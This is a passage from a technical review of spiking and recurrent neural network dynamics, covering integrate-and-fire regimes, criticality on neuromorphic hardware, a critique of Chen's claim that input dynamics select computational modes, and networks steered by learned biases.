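All of these networks consist of rate units, whose outputs vary smoothly. The usual starting point for networks that communicate in spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V obeys

τV′ = −V + RI

where I is the input current, R is the neuron's resistance and τ is its membrane time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value. The neuron then ignores its input for a short refractory period.

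Take a time constant of 20 ms, a threshold of 20 mV, a reset value of 10 mV and a refractory period of 2 ms. If RI stays at 25 mV, the voltage climbs from 10 mV towards 25 mV and crosses the threshold after

20 × ln((25 − 10)/(25 − 20)) ≈ 22 ms

Adding the refractory period gives one spike every 24 ms, or about 42 per second, at regular intervals. If RI stays at 19 mV, the neuron never fires. But if RI fluctuates randomly around 19 mV, the voltage sometimes crosses the threshold, and the neuron fires at irregular times. The same neuron can therefore fire regularly or irregularly depending on its input.

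Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, used these values to map the states of whole networks. He varied the strength of an inhibitory synapse relative to an excitatory one, and the rate of spikes arriving from outside. Each neuron had four times as many excitatory connections as inhibitory ones, so the two balanced at a relative strength of 4. Brunel measured the outside rate in multiples of the rate that would just bring a neuron to threshold without help from the rest of the network. His simulations of 12,500 neurons produced four states:

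| Relative strength of inhibition | Outside input | Activity of the whole network | Firing of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Almost fully synchronised | Regular and fast |
| 5 | 2 | Roughly constant | Irregular, about 38 spikes per second |
| 6 | 4 | Oscillates at about 180 Hz | Irregular, about 61 spikes per second |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | Oscillates at about 22 Hz | Irregular, about 5.5 spikes per second |

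Where inhibition dominates, raising the rate of external input alone can take a network from slow oscillation to steady activity and then to fast oscillation. This comparison again holds the whole network fixed, because changing the input rate, unlike changing the strength of inhibition, leaves the weights the same.

Brunel could predict much of this from the network's parameters. Fast oscillations arise because a rise in activity triggers inhibition after a transmission delay, and their period is about four times that delay. With the 1.5 ms delay in his simulations, that gives 167 Hz. For the steady state in the second row, his simplest formula predicts a firing rate of 40 spikes per second, close to the 38 in the simulation. In the theory, firing stayed irregular when he removed all randomness from the outside input, so the irregularity comes from the random wiring.

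Brunel's map describes a network's activity but not what it computes. In *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks*, Ekelmans, Kraynyukova and Tchumatchenko (2023) extended the analysis to computation in networks of 4,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They approximated each neuron's response at low firing rates with a power law, which reduced the network to two equations, one for excitatory neurons and one for inhibitory neurons.

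The equations predict when excitatory neurons will fire less as the input grows. This can happen only if the inhibitory neurons' share of the outside input, divided by the excitatory neurons' share, exceeds the strength of inhibition onto inhibitory neurons divided by its strength onto excitatory neurons. Ekelmans and colleagues used such a network to compute exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either input alone excited the network, but both together recruited enough inhibition to quiet it. This example shows what a strong nonlinearity can do with fixed weights, but not a switch between computations, because the network computed the same function throughout.

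### A disputed transition

Researchers dispute whether integrate-and-fire networks have a counterpart to the order-chaos transition. In 2014 Srdjan Ostojic argued that they do. He varied only the strength of the synapses in a sparse random network of 10,000 neurons, making them progressively stronger. Up to about 0.5 mV per spike, the network's average firing rate matched the prediction of a theory that treats each neuron's rate as constant. Beyond that, the neurons fired much faster than the theory predicted. Ostojic concluded that the network had entered a second kind of asynchronous activity, in which the rates of individual neurons fluctuate strongly. A matching network of rate units became chaotic at almost the same synaptic strength.

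Engelken, Farkhooi and colleagues (2016), in *A reanalysis of "Two types of asynchronous activity"*, reproduced the mismatch with the theory but argued that the agreement with the rate network was a coincidence. When they quadrupled both the number of neurons and the connections per neuron, the mismatch began at 0.3 mV, while the rate network's transition moved to 0.96 mV. When they removed the transmission delay, the large mismatch disappeared, although the predicted transition does not depend on the delay.

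Engelken and colleagues also looked for the slowing that should accompany a transition of this kind. The rate network took longer and longer to recover from a small push as it neared its transition. The spiking network recovered in roughly one membrane time constant at every synaptic strength, even when they averaged over 1.42 million pushes. They attributed the strong fluctuations to a peculiarity of the neuron model, whose voltage can swing far below its normal range and then rebound with a burst of spikes.

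Ostojic had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Response to Comment on "Two types of asynchronous activity"* (2015). He shortened the refractory period, which raises the maximum firing rate. This made no difference with weak synapses, but with strong ones both the average rate and the fluctuations grew drastically, including in the larger network his critics had used. He attributed the result in the network without delays to spikes arriving while their target neurons were refractory, which happens when neurons fire in synchrony. Engelken and colleagues, however, found no extra synchrony by their own measure. Ostojic conceded that the spiking network showed no obvious slowing, but replied that he had claimed the fluctuations were strong, not that they were slow.

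The refractory-period test is good evidence that strong synapses change what limits the activity, and the missing slowdown is equally good evidence that this network does not undergo the same transition as the rate network. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) later gave a more specific account in *Intrinsically-generated fluctuating activity in excitatory-inhibitory networks*. They found two fluctuating regimes in rate networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. At moderate coupling, inhibition is enough to limit the fluctuations, but at strong coupling only the maximum firing rate limits them. They reported signs of the second regime in integrate-and-fire networks.

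The dispute is about one network and one mechanism, not about whether spiking networks can be chaotic in this way. In *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*, Harish and Hansel (2015) found chaotic fluctuations in firing rates when synapses were strong enough, with slow inhibition as one possible cause. Hansel was also an author of the reanalysis.

### Simple and difficult tasks on a 32-neuron chip

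Another boundary in spiking networks separates activity that dies out from activity that grows. The branching ratio m is the average number of spikes that one spike triggers in the next time step. If m is below 1, one spike starts a cascade of 1/(1 − m) spikes on average, counting itself, so a ratio of 0.9 gives 10 spikes and 0.99 gives 100. At m = 1 the network is critical, and the average cascade would be infinite in an infinitely large network. The time over which activity stays correlated with its own past also grows without limit as m approaches 1. Researchers have often assumed that networks compute best at the critical point.

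In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, a chip whose circuits physically imitate integrate-and-fire neurons. The prototype had 32 neurons with 32 incoming synapses each. The control parameter was the number of each neuron's synapses assigned to outside input, with the rest left for signals from other neurons.

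All weights started at zero and changed under a local rule. The rule tended to strengthen every synapse, but weakened a synapse when its spikes arrived just after the receiving neuron had fired. This kept the neurons firing at about 20 spikes per second. With little outside input, the network could sustain that rate only by developing strong recurrent connections. Cramer and colleagues let 100 networks develop at each input setting, then froze the weights for their measurements.

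With about a quarter of the synapses assigned to input, activity came in irregular bursts, and the branching ratio approached 1 from below. Burst sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, and in software simulations of larger networks, the largest bursts grew with the network. Theory predicts both results for a critical network. With more outside input, the networks moved away from criticality and their firing became less synchronised.

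For the tasks, the network received a single random train of spikes, divided into steps of 1 ms. The readout was a linear classifier trained on the activity of 16 randomly chosen neurons. It had to output how many spikes had arrived in the last n steps in the n-bit sum task, and whether that number was odd or even in the n-bit parity task.

Networks performed best away from criticality on the 5-bit sum task and close to it on the 25-bit sum. Parity, which also needs nonlinear processing, benefited more from criticality than the sum did. When the readout could observe only four neurons instead of eight, the advantage of being near criticality grew for 5-bit parity but not for the 5-bit sum. In a third task, the readout had to imitate a nonlinear system with memory, and performance again peaked closer to criticality as the task became harder.

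Differences in memory explain much of this pattern. Far from criticality, single neurons carried a lot of information about very recent input but lost it within about 20 ms. Near criticality, they carried less at any one moment but kept it for about 60 ms. The total information about the input, summed over all delays, stayed roughly constant. This resembles the fixed total capacity in the theorem of Dambre and colleagues, although the measure is different. Near criticality, more of the network's memory is of older input, which is irrelevant to a short task and interferes with newer input.

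Other measures, including how much information neurons stored and passed to one another, peaked near criticality. Cramer and colleagues therefore found that general capacity was greatest where performance on their simplest task suffered. An evaluator who measured only general capacity would have chosen the wrong setting for that task.

### Switching between tasks

Cramer and colleagues also tested whether a network could switch between input strengths. They took networks that had developed near criticality, with 30% of synapses assigned to input, and raised the share to 80%. After about 50 weight updates, the networks matched ones that had developed at 80% from the start in both branching ratio and performance. The reverse change took about 500 updates. These correspond to 50 and 500 seconds of biological time, but the chip runs about a thousand times faster. Networks did better on 5-bit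 parity at 80% and on 15-bit parity at 30%.

The networks needed those weight updates to reach their new operating point, so the comparison fixes the architecture but not the weights. It shows that input can guide a network's weights towards a useful regime, but not that one set of weights supports both regimes. Even the architecture was not strictly constant, because each synapse assigned to outside input left one fewer for recurrent signals. Changing the rate of the incoming spikes avoids the change in architecture, and Cramer and colleagues report that it had the same effects on criticality and performance. In the experiment by Rajan and colleagues, by contrast, the weights never changed.

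### Long memory without criticality

Two years later, much of the same group studied the full-size chip. Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware*, used 512 neurons, each with about 100 recurrent connections. A simpler rule raised a neuron's incoming recurrent weights when it fired below a target of 10 spikes per second and lowered them when it fired above that target. Weaker input again led to stronger recurrent weights. Once input fell below about 800 outside spikes per second per neuron, the network's activity stayed correlated with its past for longer as the input weakened further. These correlations eventually lasted more than 500 ms, although single neurons had time constants of only about 20 ms.

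These long correlations arose because the whole network switched at random between a low-activity state and a high-activity state, not from the near-critical fluctuations the researchers had expected. A two-state model reproduced the correlation times at low input, and the bursts did not follow the power law expected at criticality. The switching continued with the weights frozen, so it did not depend on ongoing weight changes. In simulations of up to 1,024 neurons, larger networks switched less readily, and their correlation times rose above one second.

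Long correlation times are therefore not enough to show that a network is near criticality. This weakens part of the case that the 32-neuron chip was near criticality. Cramer and colleagues cited a nearly perfect match between the measured correlation time and the one calculated from the branching ratio, but they estimated that ratio by predicting each time step's activity from the previous step's. Any activity whose correlations decay exponentially will produce such a match, whatever its cause. For example, a network switching randomly between two states with a correlation time of 500 ms, measured every 5 ms, would have an estimated branching ratio of 0.99.

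The power-law bursts and their growth with network size are better evidence that the smaller network was near criticality, because the larger chip did not show such bursts. The two networks also developed under different learning rules, so their long memory may have different causes. The task results do not depend on what produced the long memory, because they compare performance at different input settings.

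## Input timing: the claim that a signal's dynamics select a spiking network's mode

In the experiments on input strength, a stronger signal could move a network from one kind of activity to another. Xia Chen's *Dynamical Alignment* is about how the input changes over time. Chen argues that a spiking network works in one of two modes, depending on whether its input signals expand or contract. The strength of the evidence for this depends on what Chen held fixed.

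### Turning a number into a signal

Chen starts with static data, such as an image of a handwritten digit. An algorithm called UMAP, which compresses data while keeping similar items close together, first reduces the image's 784 pixels to seven numbers. Each number u then sets the starting state of its own oscillator:

x(0) = u, y(0) = 0.2u, z(0) = −u

The oscillator then evolves according to

x′ = y

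y′ = −2x − 0.1x³ − δy + 0.1z

z′ = −x − δz + 0.1xy

Here x acts like the position of a weight on a spring, y is its velocity, and z is a third variable weakly coupled to them. The damping parameter δ drains energy from the motion when it is positive and adds energy when it is negative.

Chen runs each oscillator for 8 units of time and samples x, y and z at five evenly spaced moments. With seven oscillators, the network receives 21 values at each of the five time steps, directly as input currents. Signals travel only forward, through three hidden layers of 500 integrate-and-fire neurons to an output layer with one neuron per digit. At each step, a neuron keeps about 95% of its voltage, adds its new input and fires if the total exceeds its threshold. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron spikes most.

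Chen classifies the signals by their Lyapunov sum, the sum of the oscillator's three Lyapunov exponents. Imagine a small cloud of starting states. The Lyapunov sum is the average rate at which the logarithm of the cloud's volume grows. At any point, this rate equals the sum of the derivatives of x′, y′ and z′ with respect to x, y and z:

∂x′/∂x + ∂y′/∂y + ∂z′/∂z = 0 − δ − δ = −2δ

The result doesn't depend on the state, so the Lyapunov sum is exactly −2δ. It is +3 at δ = −1.5 and −20 at δ = 10.

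A signal can fade slowly even when the volume shrinks rapidly. For small signals, and ignoring the weak coupling to z, the position obeys the equation of a damped spring, x″ + δx′ + 2x = 0. The spring loses its motion fastest at δ = √8 ≈ 2.8. Stronger damping makes it return to rest more slowly, so the most strongly damped signals outlast the moderately damped ones. At δ = 2 the signal decays at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, and less than a thousandth of it remains after 8 units. At δ = 10 the slowest part decays at a rate of only about 0.2, and about a fifth remains after the same time.

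### Sparse and dense firing

Chen trained networks at 17 values of δ, with ten runs at each. The training set was 6,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the test set was another 1,000. These are some of the results:

| Damping δ | Lyapunov sum | Mean accuracy | Spikes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +3 | 93.9% | 19.2 |
| −0.3 | +0.6 | 93.0% | 13.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 92.8% | 7.4 |
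| 0.3 | −0.6 | 92.5% | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | −3 | 92.0% | 4.2 |
| 10 | −20 | 93.3% | 4.9 |

Chen calls the two ends of this range the expansive and dissipative modes. In the expansive mode, neurons in the hidden layers fired in about 38% to 46% of time steps, compared with 5% to 15% in the dissipative mode. Chen interprets the first as a dense code that uses more energy to gain accuracy, and the second as a sparse code that relies on precise timing. But with only five time steps, the timing can't be very precise.

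Networks in the expansive mode also tolerated the loss of spikes better. Chen deleted a random share of the spikes in the hidden layers of trained networks. With 10% of spikes deleted, accuracy barely changed in the expansive mode, from 93.4% to 92.9%, but fell from 91.0% to 79.2% in the dissipative mode. With 40% deleted, accuracy was 88.2% in the expansive mode and 13.1% in the dissipative mode; guessing would score about 10%. This is good evidence that the densely firing networks had more redundancy.

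The differences in accuracy are much smaller. Across the whole sweep, mean accuracy ranged only from 92.0% to 93.9%, with standard deviations near one percentage point. Chen describes two peaks with a "performance valley" between them. Averaging neighbouring settings gives 93.9% for the three most expansive, 92.4% for the seven from δ = 0.3 to δ = 4, and 93.1% for the three most dissipative. The valley is probably real, but it is shallow. When Chen ran δ = 2 again for a separate comparison, the mean was 91.3% instead of 92.9%, a larger gap than that between the valley and the dissipative peak.

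The valley may occur because the oscillator's signals die away fastest there, leaving almost no usable signal in the later samples. A follow-up study from December 2025, Chen's *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, supports this. Chen trained an ordinary network on only the last moment of each signal. Accuracy was 92.7% at δ = 10, 22.4% at δ = 2, and 10.6%, close to chance, at δ = 2.5.

In the first study, Chen instead attributes the valley to low "active information storage", a measure of how well a signal's value at one moment predicts its value at the next. The two explanations are compatible, because a signal that spends most of its time near zero has little variation to predict. But information storage predicts accuracy poorly elsewhere. Chen also tested six well-known chaotic systems as encoders and reported a correlation of 0.93 between information storage and accuracy, whereas the tabulated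 values give a correlation of about −0.2.

### What was fixed

Chen trained a new network for each value of δ, adjusting the neurons' thresholds and decay rates as well as the weights. The sweep therefore shows that networks with the same architecture develop different firing patterns when trained on different signals. Chen did not test a trained network on signals from the other mode in either the main or the supplementary experiments, so the results do not show a single network switching between modes.

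Chen's comparison with software on fixed hardware therefore does not fit this design.

The network also has no loops, so it cannot have several collective attractors or become chaotic as the recurrent networks in earlier sections can. It can only change regime as a single integrate-and-fire neuron does, from silence to firing as its input grows. Chen calls the rise in spikes a phase transition at a Lyapunov sum of zero. The rise is steep, but the count passes through 4.8, 7.4, 12.0 and 13.7 million as δ falls from 0.15 to −0.3. Over the same range, the signals from the oscillator that generates the input change from fading to growing, so the clearest change of regime is in the oscillator.

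### Timing or strength?

Expansive signals also become much stronger, so their effects are hard to attribute to timing. Chen measured the current entering the first layer of trained networks with a firing threshold of 1. The mean current was about 421 in the expansive mode (standard deviation about 5,300) and 0.028 in the dissipative mode (standard deviation about 0.2). A network that receives input hundreds of times its threshold should fire densely, whatever the timing.

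Chen's comparison of chaotic encoders helps separate the two explanations. The Lorenz system contracts strongly, with a Lyapunov sum of −13.7, so it should produce sparse firing if contraction determines the spike count. It produced 18.2 million spikes, almost as many as the most expansive oscillator. The Duffing-type oscillator described above has nearly the same Lyapunov sum, −14, but produced only 4.4 million. One obvious difference is signal size, since the Lorenz variables swing across tens of units while the damped oscillator's signals shrink from their starting values. Across these encoders, spike count seems to follow signal strength more closely than contraction.

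Signal strength also complicates the comparison with ordinary networks. On expansive signals, the spiking network beat an ordinary network of the same shape by 2.15 percentage points, 93.9% to 91.8%. But the ordinary network had scored 93.1% at δ = 0, so its decline accounts for more than half of that lead. In the follow-up, Chen found that ordinary networks became numerically unstable on expansive signals unless an extra step normalised the activity in each layer. A spiking neuron limits this problem because it sends at most one spike per step, however large its input. That may be a practical advantage, but it comes from handling large inputs, not from using temporal patterns.

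### The proposed mechanism

Chen explains the two modes by comparing two timescales. The first is the input's correlation time, which measures how long the signal stays similar to itself. It was about 0.8 units at δ = 2, 2.6 at δ = 10 and more than 25 at δ = −1.5. The second is the neuron's membrane time constant. Since the neuron keeps 95% of its voltage over a step of 1.6 units, the constant is

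τ_m = −1.6 / ln(0.95) ≈ 31 units

On this account, the fast fluctuations of a signal with a short correlation time trigger sparse, informative spikes. When the correlation time is long, the fluctuations are slow and the membrane supposedly suppresses them, so the network compensates with a stronger average current and fires densely.

The suppression step is wrong for inputs of equal variance. Suppose the voltage obeys τ_m V′ = −V + I, where the current I fluctuates randomly with variance σ² and correlation time τ_c. The long-run variance of the voltage is then

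σ² τ_c / (τ_c + τ_m)

A leaky membrane smooths out fast fluctuations and lets slow ones through, so the voltage retains more of the input's variance as the correlation time τ_c increases. With a membrane time constant of 31 units, it would retain about 2% of that variance at a τ_c of 0.8, 8% at 2.6 and 45% at 25. In Chen's formula, longer correlations reduce the voltage fluctuations. The formula applies when σ²τ_c is constant, so that slower inputs also have a smaller variance, but Chen applies it with σ² constant.

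The theory also assumes a long, steady random input. Chen's signals last 8 units, about a quarter of the membrane time constant, and the expansive ones grow throughout. By the last of the five steps, a neuron that hasn't fired still retains about 81% of the input it received in the first. Its state is therefore nearly a plain sum of its inputs, and their order matters little. Correlation time doesn't predict the valley either. The signal at δ = 2 has a shorter correlation time than the one at δ = 10, so by this theory it should suit sparse coding at least as well. Chen needs the separate measure of information storage to explain why it doesn't.

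In a follow-up that bears more directly on the membrane's role, Chen trained spiking networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, feeding them the cart's ordinary state with no oscillator. The networks differed in the fraction of voltage their neurons kept from one step to the next. On the hardest version of the task, which none had seen in training, the average reward was 182 when neurons kept 50% of their voltage, 179 at 70%, 177 at 90% and 186 at 100%, meaning no leak. These settings correspond to time constants from about 1.4 steps to infinity. If performance depended on matching the membrane's timescale to the input's, one of them should have stood out, but none did. Very rapid forgetting does matter, since networks that kept 30% or less failed to learn the task.

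### Digits, photographs, poles and patterns

Chen also tested several larger or more varied tasks. On the full MNIST set, a spiking network driven by Lorenz signals scored 96.98%. An ordinary network scored 96.99% when given the same seven UMAP numbers and 98.16% when given the raw pixels. The Lorenz network beat spiking networks using each of seven conventional encodings of the raw pixels, the best of which scored 95.1%, and it needed fewer spikes than any of them.

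UMAP probably accounts for much of the accuracy, since an ordinary network reached 97% using only UMAP's seven numbers. Chen checked this by applying several conventional encodings to UMAP's output, and they performed worse than they had without it. But the reported results omit the simplest control, which is to feed the seven numbers into the spiking network as constant currents. In a smaller experiment, using one sample of the trajectory instead of five lowered accuracy from about 94% to 92%. Timing could explain that difference, but so could the extra steps, which let each neuron emit up to five spikes instead of one.

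The next test, on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, did include a constant-input control. Chen attached different classifiers to ResNet-18, a standard image network trained on a larger collection. Before classification, a trainable layer compressed the image features to between 32 and 512 numbers.

| Classifier | Accuracy with 32 features | Accuracy with 512 features |
|---|---|---|
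| Ordinary network | 61.6% | 71.7% |
| Spiking network, constant input | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| Spiking network, expansive signals | 68.6% | 74.4% |
| Spiking network, dissipative signals | 68.5% | 74.7% |

With constant input, the spiking network beat the ordinary network by 2.46 to 6.21 percentage points. Chen wrongly credits that lead to the encoded signals, but the oscillator added only another 0.25 to 1.18 points. The two modes differed in accuracy by at most 0.35 points, and the expansive networks used at most about 15% more spikes than the dissipative ones, compared with about four times as many in the digit experiments. The oscillator did speed up training. With 32 features, expansive signals cut it from 86 epochs (passes through the training data) to 27. The unmodified ResNet-18 was the most accurate, at 75.3%.

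For a task that unfolds over time, Chen used CartPole, the pole-balancing problem. An agent solved it by averaging at least 475 points out of 500 over 100 attempts. Chen trained 30 agents of each kind for 800 attempts. Seven expansive agents, six dissipative agents, one agent from the valley and two agents with ordinary networks succeeded. These differences could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.15 for the expansive agents against the ordinary ones and p ≈ 0.25 for the dissipative agents against the ordinary ones.

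Average reward gives stronger evidence for part of the claim. The dissipative agents averaged 398, compared with 291 for the ordinary networks. But the agents from the valley averaged 358, more than the expansive agents' 329. Chen calls the valley agents ineffective and the expansive ones successful explorers, based on one success for the valley agents and seven for the expansive ones. The experiment also didn't test a spiking agent without an oscillator, so it cannot show how much of the dissipative agents' advantage came from the signals.

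The largest effect appeared in a synthetic task that Chen compares to how the brain combines features such as colour and shape. Each example was a noisy list of 1,000 numbers, and the network had to decide whether it contained both target patterns. UMAP first compressed the list to 64 numbers. Mean accuracy over 30 runs was 96.8% with expansive signals, 79.3% with dissipative signals, 66.8% in the valley and 69.8% for an ordinary network.

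All but the first of these averages have standard deviations of about 23 percentage points, almost exactly the spread expected if every run either reached about 97% or stayed at chance, 50%. The encodings may therefore have differed mainly in how often training succeeded, though confirming this would require the results for individual runs. The task doesn't require any special ability to combine features over time. The target patterns consist entirely of ones, so summing the roughly 250 relevant entries in the original list would separate the two classes. The result is evidence that expansive signals made this network easier to train after compression, but it provides little evidence about what ordinary networks can compute.

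### Changing the signal after training

No independent group appears to have replicated the study or published a reply. But the follow-up contains the kind of test that the first study lacked. Chen trained spiking networks at one value of δ and then, without retraining, tested them at others. This is a fully fixed comparison. The data were smaller digit images with 64 pixels, and each signal had 30 samples over 4 units of time. Mean accuracies over ten runs included these:

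| Trained at | Tested at δ = −1.5 | Tested at δ = 0.3 | Tested at δ = 2 | Tested at δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = −1.5 | 92.9% | 29.0% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| δ = 0.3 | 81.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| δ = 2 | 70.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| δ = 10 | 69.1% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

A network trained on expansive signals nearly failed on contracting ones, so changing the input's dynamics broke its computation rather than switching it to a second useful mode. The networks trained at δ = 0.3 worked across the whole range, so one set of weights can read digits from both expansive and contracting signals. This shows tolerance of different inputs, but accuracy on a single task cannot show whether the network had switched to a different way of computing.

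Such tolerance also does not require a network that processes signals over time. Chen also averaged each signal over time and gave the result to an ordinary network. When trained at δ = 10, this network scored 92.3% at δ = −1.5, against 69.1% for the spiking network. It was less dependable in other cases. When trained at δ = −1.5, it scored only 4.9% at δ = 10.

The valley disappeared in these experiments. Networks trained and tested at the same δ scored between 94.2% and 94.8% at every setting from 0.3 to 10. Chen now presents moderate damping as the best condition for learning features that carry over to new situations. The different images and denser sampling could explain the change in the digit results, but the pole-balancing experiments used the original sampling. Given enough training, spiking agents at δ = 2 averaged 195 points in the training environment, close to the ordinary network's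 199. In the hardest unfamiliar environment, they averaged 126 points and the ordinary network averaged 35. The spiking agents typically needed about 2,060 attempts to learn the task. Agents in the first study had only 800, so the valley in that study may partly reflect slow learning.

### Separating timing from strength

An experimenter could settle the original claim by training one network on signals from the whole range of δ and then freezing everything, including the thresholds, decay rates and output layer. Expansive signals would still be stronger, so the experimenter would also need to rescale the signals so that the current entering the first layer had the same mean and variance at every δ. To complete the test, the experimenter would add a condition that changes a signal's size but keeps its time course, and another that shuffles the order of its values.

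If timing selects the mode, the contrast between sparse and dense firing should survive the rescaling and weaken when the samples are shuffled. If signal strength selects it, the contrast should vanish after rescaling, and a contracting signal should produce dense firing once it is amplified. The strongly contracting Lorenz signals produced dense firing, which is a reason to expect that strength will explain most of the difference. Even if timing does control the firing, that would establish only two levels of activity. To count as computational modes, each would have to outperform the other on some task with the same frozen weights. The digit networks have only about 500,000 weights, so the experiment would take little compute.

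## Biases, gains and task cues: many computations from one set of weights

Chen used signals that change over time to try to select how a network computes, but constant signals have given clearer results. With its weights frozen, a network can classify clothing with one set of biases and Japanese characters with another, or reverse its response to a stimulus when a cue changes. How much a constant signal can change a network's computation depends on how the weights were obtained and how well the signal fits them.

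### A task cue is a set of biases

Neuroscientists often train one recurrent network on many tasks and give it a constant cue that indicates the current one. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, used networks that, leaving out noise, follow the rule

τh′ = −h + σ(Wh + Bu + b)

Here h is the state, u is the input, W holds the recurrent weights, B the input weights and b the biases. The function σ is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. Some input channels describe the stimulus, and another 15 carry the cue, one for each task. The current task's channel is set to 1 and the other 14 to 0.

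We can split Bu into a stimulus part, B_s s, and a cue part, B_c c. When task k is the current one, multiplying B_c by the cue simply picks out its kth column, w_k. The sum inside σ is then

Wh + B_s s + (b + w_k)

The cue appears only inside the brackets, so giving the network the cue for task k is the same as changing its biases from b to b + w_k. Fifteen cues therefore give 15 sets of biases. Conversely, for any learned set of biases b*, a cue channel with input weights b* − b has the same effect as replacing b with b*. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the internal activity of language models, have a similar form.

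The single unit with a self-connection showed the same equivalence. In a network of 256 units with fixed input weights, however, 15 cue channels can shift the biases in at most 15 of 256 independent directions. Training the biases directly therefore gives more control than choosing among existing cues.

### Random weights with learned biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, asked how much a network can do if training changes nothing but its biases. They considered an extreme case in which the weights are random and have never been trained for any task. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is

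y(x) = Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x + b_i)

with one term for each hidden unit. The input weights w_i and output weights a_i come from a uniform distribution between −R and R and then stay frozen.

Their first theorem concerns any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. For any error tolerance and any chance of failure above zero, there is a width at which the random network will, with the required probability, have some choice of biases that brings its output within the tolerance for every input in the set. The response curve φ must meet certain conditions, including being continuous and exactly zero below some threshold. The widely used ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, qualifies.

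The proof starts from older theorems, which guarantee that some finite ordinary network, with all its parameters inside a range narrower than R, approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain a near-copy of each unit in that network. The biases then switch off all the other units. Because the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit's output at zero for every input.

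A network must be enormously wide to contain those copies by chance. A unit with d inputs and l outputs has d + l weights that must all match. If each must lie within 0.1R of its target, the chance is 0.1 per weight and 10^−(d+l) for the whole unit. With one input and one output, one random unit in 100 matches. With images of 784 pixels and ten output classes, one in 10^794 does. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the proof greatly overestimates the width needed in practice. They present the theorem as an existence result, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right biases.

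Under a second theorem, a wide enough recurrent network with random weights can imitate any continuous dynamical system whose states stay within a bounded region, to any accuracy, for a finite number of steps, if the network's biases and starting state are suitable. The copied units must also have the right connections to one another, so copying a ten-unit network means matching 100 recurrent weights at once, as well as the input and output weights.

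The restriction to finite time matters for claims about regimes because attractors describe long-run behavior. A network can follow a trajectory closely for a fixed number of steps and then depart from it, much as the single unit lost its bit just past the bifurcation.

### Seven tasks, one set of random weights

Training succeeded at widths far smaller than the proof suggests. Williams and colleagues built a network with 32,000 hidden units, froze its random weights and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven tasks. Each task was to sort small greyscale images into ten classes. The images showed clothing in one task and handwritten digits or characters from various scripts in the others.

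Each task required training 32,000 biases, compared with about 25 million parameters for a fully trained network of the same size. The bias-trained network performed about as well on most tasks and was significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters. The seven sets of biases contain 224,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number of frozen weights.

This is strong evidence that a network can have a large repertoire without changing its weights. But the signal that selects from the repertoire is also large. The weights are random, so everything the network learned about a task is in that task's 32,000 biases. Comparing parameter counts also leaves out how much wider the bias-trained network is. A fully trained network with 32,000 parameters would have only about 40 hidden units for these images. When Williams and colleagues matched the number of trained parameters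 on the clothing task, the larger bias-trained networks did slightly worse than the fully trained ones.

They also tested whether learned biases only switch units on and off, as in the proof. On handwritten digits, they compared training biases with training an on-off mask for the same 10,000 random hidden units. Bias training reached 93.4% accuracy and mask training 91.9%. The mask kept about 4,500 units on. In the bias-trained network, about 6,200 units varied appreciably from image to image, and treating only those as active lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The two methods chose overlapping sets of units, but the overlap was smaller than between two runs of mask training. Biases therefore seem to do some of the selecting described in the proof while also adjusting how the active units respond.

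In a recurrent network, biases can also change how strongly units influence one another. Near a fixed point, the effective strength of a connection is its weight multiplied by the slope of the receiving unit's response curve, and a bias can change that slope. When Williams and colleagues trained biases to generate a cosine wave, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix stayed the same, but the matrix of effective connections developed pairs of large complex eigenvalues, which produce oscillations.

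If slopes never exceed 1, biases can weaken a connection but can't make it stronger than its weight. Bias training failed to produce a van der Pol oscillation, a standard nonlinear rhythm, when the coupling strength g was below 1. At g = 0.9, the network reproduced the first peak and then went flat. Networks with the same number of trainable parameters, but with weights among them, were not sensitive to the initial coupling strength.

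The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the range of the weights stays constant as the network grows. The experiment shrank the weights as the width increased, which kept the coupling strength, g, constant. In a network of N units with weights between −R and R, g = R√(N/3). With R = 1 and 1,000 units, g is about 18, far above the usual threshold for chaos. Coupling strength thus limits what biases can achieve in a network of practical size.

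### Changing the regime with two numbers

Ogawa, Fumarola and Mazzucato (2023) used a much smaller control signal in *Multitasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks*. They gave each unit of a random recurrent network a constant input, or baseline, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. They adjusted only its mean and variance, and didn't fit individual baselines to a task. Each unit's response rose from 0 to 1 around a threshold.

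With the same weight statistics and gain, the network had four possible regimes. It could settle at a single fixed point, become chaotic, have two stable fixed points, or have a fixed point coexisting with chaotic activity. In the last two regimes, the starting state determined which of the two the network reached. Networks with much steeper response curves also had a regime in which weak and strong chaos coexisted.

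These regimes depend on how many units are near their thresholds, where the response is steepest. In this model, time advances in steps, and the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = ½ ln(average squared slope)

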